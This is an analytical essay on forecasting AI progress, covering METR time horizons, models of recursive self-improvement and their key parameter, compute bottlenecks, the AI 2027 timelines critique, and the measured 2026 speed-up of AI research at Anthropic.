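A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times 16 hours. A 16-hour horizon therefore has to double almost exactly seven times to reach a year of work ($2^7 = 128$). The table counts the doublings from April 2026, when Mythos Preview reached a horizon of about 16 hours.

| Assumed pace | Time for seven doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months each, as in 2019–2025 | 49 months | May 2030 |
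| 131 days each, as since 2023 | 30 months | October 2028 |
| 89 days each, as since 2024 | 20 months | End of 2027 |
| 131 days for the first, then 10% less each time | 22 months | Early 2028 |

The last row describes hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take 1,310 days in total and be complete by late 2029, whereas the horizon in the other rows is finite at every date. After one year, the horizon would be about 138 hours under hyperbolic growth and about 110 hours with a constant doubling time of 131 days. The error range for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so another year of measurements with similar uncertainty couldn't distinguish between these two kinds of growth.

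None of the constant doubling rates produces a near-vertical rise. If the task-length horizon directly measured ability, it would have to double about every five weeks to produce such a rise, and the fastest measured pace is a doubling every thirteen weeks. But on long tasks, the horizon becomes a poor measure of ability. A hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity is therefore less strange than it sounds, because an infinite horizon would not imply infinite ability.

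### How a horizon can become infinite

Kwa and colleagues remark that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. The horizon is the task length at which an agent's success rate drops below half, and no such length exists if the rate stays above half however long the task.

Suppose the rate falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards a floor $F$ on very long ones, according to

$$p(t) = F + \frac{1-F}{1 + t/10},$$

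with $t$ in hours. Setting $p$ to one half and solving for $t$ gives the horizon:

$$h = \frac{5}{0.5 - F}.$$

This is a hyperbola in $F$. The table shows what happens when the floor rises a little.

| Floor | 50% horizon | Success on 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 hours | 45% |
| 45% | 100 hours | 50% |
| 49% | 500 hours | 54% |
| 50% | infinite | 55% |

If the floor rose by one percentage point a month, the horizon would go from just over a working week to infinity in ten months. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on 100-hour tasks would rise from 45% to 55%. These numbers are invented, but any agent whose success rate levels off would behave this way.

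Cotra suggests that success might level off because longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, since each step depends on everything before it. A month-long project is much easier to split up, and a project of several years nearly always has to be divided. She suspects that most very long software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If that were strictly true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could also run projects of any size, with some acting as managers who assign the pieces.

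She doubts this would fully work. Even well-organized teams benefit when everyone understands the whole project, and splitting six months of work into clean pieces might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to document and track far more than human teams do, and she thinks the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software. Agents have already written a web browser and a compiler to precise specifications, work that would have taken a person weeks or months.

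METR tries to keep easily divided work out of its measure, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But if Cotra is right, tasks that can't be divided run out as task length increases, so a year-long horizon may mean little more than a month-long one.

An agent that could finish software projects of any length would be enormously important, but it need not be far above human level, since people finish such projects too. Task length is measured by the time a human expert takes, so a task that no expert could complete has no length and can't be placed on the chart. A time horizon can show AI systems matching people on longer and longer work, but it can't show a climb to superintelligence, because a vertical line on the chart would only mean that the systems had reached the end of its scale.

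### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, which usually lack an automatic score and involve other people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from AI companies to argue that agents do far worse at everyday work than the charts suggest. He finds that estimates from the charts put the length of tasks agents complete with 80% success at 33 times the figure in OpenAI's data and 41 times the figure in Google's. For the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of self-improving AI, the ratios are 111 and 114.

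The longer horizons in Naam's comparison are estimates converted from models' ECI scores into METR-style task lengths, rather than METR measurements, and the conversion adds another source of error. He reports that this method gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. He calls that 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively. Naam took the Google figure from Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon.

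OpenAI published its data on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates for work that researchers delegated to agents. These rates are enough for a rough check if we assign every task in a length band the band's geometric midpoint and draw the curve from METR's formula through the two success rates for each month.

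| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so he seems to have read OpenAI's data correctly. METR measured GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March, and got 5.7 hours at 50% success and 54 minutes at 80%, about seven and four times the internal figures for the same month, respectively. Researchers may have been using other models as well, but the comparison suggests that much of the 33-fold gap comes from converting ECI scores into hours.

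A gap of four to seven times is also roughly consistent with METR's own experiment, in which contractors who didn't know the code took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's maintainers. OpenAI's researchers know their code, so if OpenAI judged task lengths by their speed, a task in its two-hour band could be a ten-hour task on METR's scale. METR had already warned on its page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean eight hours of an experienced employee's work, and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

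Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. Success also varies widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run its models. In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October success rates are compatible with this announcement, because an agent can finish some tasks of that length while failing most of them.

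Naam also argues that the gap is widening, but whether it is depends on the success rate used. In the rough check, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is only slightly slower than METR's pace since 2023. The 80% horizon barely moved over the same period. OpenAI cautions that its mix of tasks changed during that time, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

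Naam lists three objections from his critics: that ECI may be a poor basis for the estimates, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. He made little use of Anthropic's data because the company has published less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A large lead for Anthropic could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best models from any company with OpenAI's and Google's. It would do less to explain the ratios of 33 and 41, for which Naam matched the models.

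Impossible tasks could badly distort the 80% figures. Researchers try ideas that don't work, and they sometimes delegate a job with a missing file or contradictory instructions. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible for anyone, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. METR's task set contains few impossible tasks, because METR mostly bases task lengths on the times of people who succeeded. OpenAI could measure the effect by having its researchers attempt a sample of the tasks its agents failed.

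## Models of AI that improves itself

A time horizon cannot show AI going far beyond human level, so the argument that AI will do so quickly relies on feedback, in which AI does the research that improves AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

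That conclusion depends on how large each improvement is. If each machine designs a better one, but each improvement is half as large as the last, an endless series of improvements adds up to only twice the first. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He wanted each side of the debate to draw its view of these returns as a curve, so that historical evidence could count against it.

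The paper also recounts a question he put to Kurzweil, whose graph of Moore's law showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on the same historical trend. People had done the research behind that trend, so he asked why the pace should stay the same once computers could do the research instead.

### Two equations and one parameter

The usual model of this feedback needs only two assumptions. Let $S$ be software quality, meaning how much research AI can do on a given set of chips, and let $C$ be all the research effort so far. With suitable units,

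$$S = C^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = S.$$

According to the first equation, each doubling of cumulative research effort yields $r$ doublings of software quality. The second is based on the assumption that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling software quality doubles the speed of research.

To double $S$, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, but twice as much research capacity is available to do it. It takes

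$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long. If $r$ is above 1, the doublings speed up. If $r$ is below 1, they slow down.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI that writes one paper a month. After two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish in six weeks, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If it takes six papers instead, they need three months, and the doubling after that takes four and a half months.

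The table shows how many months the software takes to double a given number of times if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| $r$ | 1 doubling | 3 doublings | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 26 | 34 | 40 | 41 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 32 | 48 | 75 | 110 |
| 1 | 12 | 36 | 60 | 120 | never |
| 0.7 | 12 | 50 | 119 | 642 | never |

When $r = 1$, the two equations reduce to $dC/dt = C$, which is Kurzweil's basic equation for knowledge and computer power. Growth is then exponential. Solomonoff's and Moravec's versions are the opposite extreme, an infinite $r$. Each doubling takes no more research than the last, so it takes half as long. (This $r$ is not the exponent in the general equation for hyperbolic growth. In the present model, that exponent is $2 - 1/r$.)

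An explosive curve can look like an ordinary exponential for years. With $r = 1.2$, the first three doublings take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months. A plain exponential that doubles every 10.7 months stays within 10% of that curve throughout, and nobody can measure AI ability nearly precisely enough to tell the two apart. Yet the explosive curve reaches infinity about six and a half years after the third doubling.

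### An explosion need not be near-vertical

Researchers in this field usually call any self-sustaining acceleration of this kind an intelligence explosion, which only requires $r$ to be above 1. A near-vertical rise from human level is a stronger claim. If far-superhuman again means a thousand times human level, or ten doublings, reaching it takes more than six years in the table with $r = 1.2$. That curve eventually rises a thousandfold within a year, but only after the software has improved about 60,000-fold.

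For the whole climb from human level to take one year, the first doubling would have to take about 16 weeks if $r = 2$, eight weeks if $r = 1.2$, five weeks if $r = 1$ and one week if $r = 0.7$. Even with an infinite $r$, the first doubling could take at most six months. The starting speed matters at least as much as $r$.

Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. They expected progress to speed up sharply once AI could do all the research, because the chips that trained a model can also run many copies of it. They thought those chips could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model of the time, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. They roughly estimated that the doubling time might then fall to a month or two. From there, an $r$ of only 1.2 would be enough for a near-vertical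 rise.

The jump in starting speed would matter even if progress then slowed. With $r = 0.7$ and a first doubling of one month, software would still improve 32-fold in about ten months. But Forethought itself gives the example that the first AI able to replace researchers might need thousands of seconds of computing to do one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

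In most versions of the model, a thousandfold rise in $S$ means a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality, not machines that are a thousand times smarter. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, remark that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. They also object that the model puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With infinitely many brilliant researchers, it would give infinite progress at once, though some experiments have to finish before others can start.

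### What the estimates of r are based on

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI takes over the research, because people have been improving software for decades. Taking logarithms of $S = C^r$ and differentiating gives

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of software quality}}{\text{growth rate of cumulative research effort}}.$$

Both rates are hard to measure. Most studies measure quality by the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and effort by the number of researchers or published papers. The table below gives their central estimates, with 95% intervals for chess and for running language models, and 90% intervals for the others.

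| Field | Central $r$ | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought, from Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given | Forethought, from Epoch AI |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | not given | Forethought, from Epoch AI |
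| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Forethought, from Epoch AI |
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the five ranges excludes 1. Eth and Davidson raised the measured values, perhaps twofold for gains that multiply together, such as better training and faster running, and perhaps twofold again for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the data come from years when researchers kept getting more computing power. These corrections rest largely on judgment, and any one of them could move a typical estimate across the threshold of 1.

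Ho and Whitfill's higher figure for language models shows how fragile the measurements are. They counted papers on language processing, but language models also use ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer's shortcuts between layers came from work on image recognition. Leaving out such research makes the estimate wrong only if it grew at a different rate from the research they counted.

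Their other method uses OpenAI's own inputs. Computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Giving computing two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, makes total effort grow about 3.2-fold. If software efficiency tripled each year, then

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3.2} \approx 0.95.$$

Epoch AI's essay on software progress offers a personal best guess of tenfold improvement a year, for which the same formula gives about 2. Whether the model predicts an explosion therefore depends on a growth rate for which published estimates differ enormously.

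Tadepalli (2026) raises a different objection in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The simple model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. If the share grows too slowly, people become the bottleneck. If AI can do more tasks but no more work per chip, the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

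He uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of its tasks to estimate the returns for the share of tasks. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and the estimated returns are 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The returns for work per chip are 1.07, barely above the threshold. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations.

Tadepalli warns against reading that 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. Explosions occur in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

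His central value would also produce a fairly slow explosion. In the simple model with $r = 1.07$ and a first doubling of 12 months, ten doublings take a little over eight years, compared with ten years on a plain exponential.

### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found falling research productivity in other fields too. Tadepalli gives similar examples from AI. Researchers can remove duplicated text from training data, or correct the balance between a model's size and its data, only once, and then they have to look for harder improvements.

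Ideas getting harder to find doesn't refute an intelligence explosion, because the model already assumes it. For any finite $r$, each doubling takes more research than the last, but the loop slows down only if each takes more than twice as much. Davidson estimated that $r$ has been about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics chips, though Eth and Davidson say these figures may be somewhat too high. With $r = 5$, each doubling takes about 15% more research than the last. Ideas about chips got harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop an explosion if chips had been doing all the research.

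Returns to research may fall faster when AI is improving itself than they did in the past. While computing power grew, researchers could look for methods that work only at each new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. With a fixed stock of chips, they would lose that source of new ideas. Forethought raises this possibility as an objection to its own argument, and the historical data can't rule it out.

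### Experiments need computers

AI systems that do research also need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers four inputs separately: human labour, and the computing used for experiments, for running the AI researchers and for training the next model. A shortage of any of them could weaken the feedback.

A shortage of computing for experiments matters less if more thinking can replace the missing computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity measures how strongly companies shift from staff to computing as computing becomes relatively cheaper. Extra thinking can make up for missing computing if the elasticity is above 1, but if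 it is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers was 2.58 in one specification and −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the other. The first treats research computing as a simple quantity. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee, as one would expect if computing can replace staff. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a rising share of their budgets on computing, as one would expect if researchers were of little use without experiments.

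The data can't show which specification is right. They cover 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that research computing was always a third of training computing. In the second specification, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

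Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This is true for experiments of a fixed size, but better software also increases the effective size of the largest models. If an idea has to be shown to work at that size before anyone can rely on it, the number of useful experiments doesn't rise. Their stronger reply is that researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the result is clear.

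Even a moderate bottleneck could be decisive. Ho and Whitfill consider a formula that gives computing a fixed share of two-thirds and research labour a fixed share of one-third. If computing is held constant, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26% ($2^{1/3} = 1.26$). The effective $r$ falls to a third of its measured value, so their central estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63.

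A stricter bottleneck puts a ceiling on research effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula that many economists would find natural:

$$F = \left(\tfrac12 K^{-0.2} + \tfrac12 L^{-0.2}\right)^{-5},$$

where $K$ is computing and $L$ is research labour (equal weights are the simplest case). If both start at 1 and $L$ becomes infinite, effort rises to $2^5 = 32$ and no further. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

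If software doubles every six months today, a 30-fold speed-up would still make it double about every six days, at least until ideas became harder to find. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the article also questioned the formula's starting point. In a world with the same computers but only one slow researcher, the same reasoning would limit progress to a fixed multiple of that researcher's pace, yet hiring an ordinary staff might be enough to exceed the limit. The 30-fold ceiling depends on assuming that labour and computing are in balance today, and nobody has shown that they are.

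Training new models also takes time, often months. Eth and Davidson suggest dividing efficiency gains between speed and size. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times the effective computing in a third of the time. They expect training times to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Their expectation depends on finding efficiency gains without larger training runs, and Epoch AI's essay on software progress expresses doubt that such gains will be easy to find. Its author leans toward thinking an explosion won't happen, but gives roughly a 15% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI automates the research.

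### How long the acceleration can last

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these objections to argue against the hypothesis that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave human intelligence far behind. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He argues that ideas are becoming harder to find, that progress faces bottlenecks and physical limits, and that intelligence tends to grow more slowly than the inputs behind it. He finds that the best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, don't provide the evidence it needs.

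Thorstad is right about the burden of proof when the claim is as confident as Good's "unquestionably". His objections are weaker against the claim that an explosion is possible. Estimates of $r$ range from well below 1 to well above it, so they don't justify confidence that the feedback would die out either.

He is right to emphasize duration, because an $r$ above 1 today may not stay there. A fixed set of chips must have some best possible software, and as AI approached it, $r$ would have to fall to zero and the curve would level off like any S-curve. Forethought replies that the ceiling is unlikely to be at human level, because humans were only the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. Eth and Davidson also expect that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take far more computing than a human brain does while growing up, which would leave room for more efficient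 learning. These are good reasons to expect some room above human level, but we can't tell from them whether there is room for two more doublings or fifty.

### The curve in AI 2027

The best-known recent forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of its supporting documents, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods starts from METR's time horizons. The leading model could then do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and *Timelines Forecast* puts the doubling time at 4.5 months.

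Lifland and Jurkovic built faster-than-exponential growth into their forecast as an assumption. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve on which each doubling of AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, takes 10% less time than the last. They gave most of the remaining probability to a plain exponential. To support the faster curve, they cited METR's finding that horizons had grown faster since 2024, and argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

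The simple model gives a 10% cut per doubling when $r \approx 1.18$, close to the 1.2 in the table. But Lifland and Jurkovic applied the cut before allowing for AI that speeds up AI research, and then added that effect separately, so their cut isn't a result of feedback.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the assumption implies. The doubling times form a geometric series:

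$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

The curve reaches infinity after 45 months, around the end of 2028, whatever the starting horizon. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years. The curve reaches that level in 37 months if it starts at 15 minutes, and in just under 45 months if it starts at 15 nanoseconds, although the lower start requires about 36 more doublings. If the doubling time stayed constant, those extra doublings would add more than 13 years.

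A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start, which represents an AI that could do essentially nothing, in the full simulation, which also includes the slower curves. The median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still within two years, in 2026.

The 10% matters far more than the starting horizon, but the original forecast gave it no range of uncertainty. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and Lifland's target of ten working years, small changes have large effects:

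| Cut in doubling time after each doubling | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | never |
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

Titotal found the arguments for the curve's shape weak too. A recent speed-up could be a one-off change to a faster exponential, and many other curves also grow faster than exponentially. The comparison with people may not apply to language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for year-long projects.

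Lifland and his colleagues accepted part of the criticism. Lifland's revised version includes uncertainty about the size of the cut. The forecasters now say on the page that one of their arguments for acceleration, about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, is mistaken. They also disclosed a bug in their calculation of how much AI speeds up research along the way. For a speedup that starts at 1.1 times and eventually reaches 8.5 times, the halfway figure should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug made the median about nine months earlier.

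In May 2025, Lifland moved the medians of the two methods from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030. The forecasters kept the approach and answered the specific criticisms in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which also discusses what kinds of forecasting are useful. In December 2025 they added a notice to the original page that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they think is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. A new model replaced the original model at the end of that month.

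Later data don't yet show which curve is right. For April 2026, thirteen months after the forecast's starting point, the accelerating curve gives an 80% horizon of about 141 minutes and the plain exponential gives 111. METR measured 186 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on a newer set of tasks, but the error range includes both curves. By April 2027, the accelerating curve will reach about 52 hours and the exponential about 12, a large enough difference to tell them apart if METR can still measure horizons that long.

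## The measured speed-up of AI research in 2026

Until 2026, the argument about AI improving itself was mostly theoretical, and the estimates of $r$ came from years when people did nearly all the research. By mid-2026, AI was doing enough of the work at the leading companies for researchers to look directly for a speed-up. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI.

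### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR called the access unprecedented, though Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR could not freely inspect Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

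The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's simpler statement of this result, that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. After weighing the rest of its evidence, METR settled on a factor of about two for well-specified tasks and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

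The result depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent pace look too fast. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

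The release of the first reasoning models six months into the baseline period also complicates the comparison. Epoch AI had already found that capabilities began improving faster with those models. If Anthropic's pace had doubled once, in September 2024, and stayed constant afterwards, comparing the past year with the whole baseline period would still show a speed-up of about 1.2. That is well short of 1.9, but it shows that a single earlier change can appear as a recent speed-up.

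Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after it, could explain the scores of the public models alone. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and internal forecasts. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations,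 so publishing it might not have settled the question.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would have raised it to about 1.7 on its own.

METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Some of the public findings support the figure indirectly. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation. But it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the speed-up began. It also found that AI working entirely by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

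Training compute is only part of a company's computing. Researchers also need chips to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more of them as AI made its researchers faster. He uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour $L$ and research computing $K$:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} K^{0.45}.$$

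For software to improve three times as fast as before, labour has to increase 7.4-fold ($3^{1/0.55}$) if research computing stays fixed. If computing grows by the same factor as labour, both only have to triple. Allowing for growth in computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below 50%.

His argument starts from an incentive, so someone would have to check it against Anthropic's records. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The answer also affects whether last year's speed-up can continue. If the extra speed needed extra chips, keeping it up may need still more, and the supply of chips grows much more slowly than software can improve.

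### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy defines acceleration as dramatic if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already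 have crossed the threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that their catastrophic risk was low.

Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended filing of 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. The amended filing is therefore a forecast by people who can see the redacted data and doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

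### From twice the pace to superintelligence within a year

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress is a much bigger change than it sounds. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

She first asks how much faster software must improve to double overall progress. Since effective compute is training compute times software efficiency, the two growth rates add. Suppose software normally supplies a share $s$ of the total growth rate. If training compute doesn't speed up, software has to supply all the extra growth, and its own pace must rise by a factor of

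$$1 + \frac{1}{s}.$$

Software has to improve three times as fast as before if it supplies half the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

Software progress needs both research labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing doesn't speed up, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, so improving software two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra roughly estimates the increase in labour today at tenfold, which she compares to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

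Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which matches surprisingly well, but such surveys are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little information because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to judge such gains accurately.

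The last step in the argument is that if researchers can already do a year's work in a month, better AI should soon let them do it in less time, which would produce better AI even sooner. Cotra writes that if acceleration compounds like this, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The conclusion depends on that "if", because acceleration compounds only when each improvement in AI speeds up researchers enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas and any shortage of computing. METR measured a pace that had roughly doubled, which is compatible with this but doesn't show it. Cotra's own argument implies that progress would slow from its doubled pace if the gain in labour stayed at tenfold while ideas kept getting harder to find.

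### Eight times the code

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original work on time horizons, got a much smaller estimate from a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, described an eightfold increase in code output. In a July note for METR (2026), Kwa asked how much more research that increase represents.

If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and research depends equally on code and on everything else, then multiplying the code by 8 multiplies research by

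$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

The result stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 under other assumptions about how well code can substitute for the rest of the work. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code. Kwa also gives reasons why these figures may be too high. AI may write twice as many lines as a person for the same function, in which case the eightfold increase is really fourfold and the gain in research is only twofold. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, since people ask for more when it takes almost no effort to produce.

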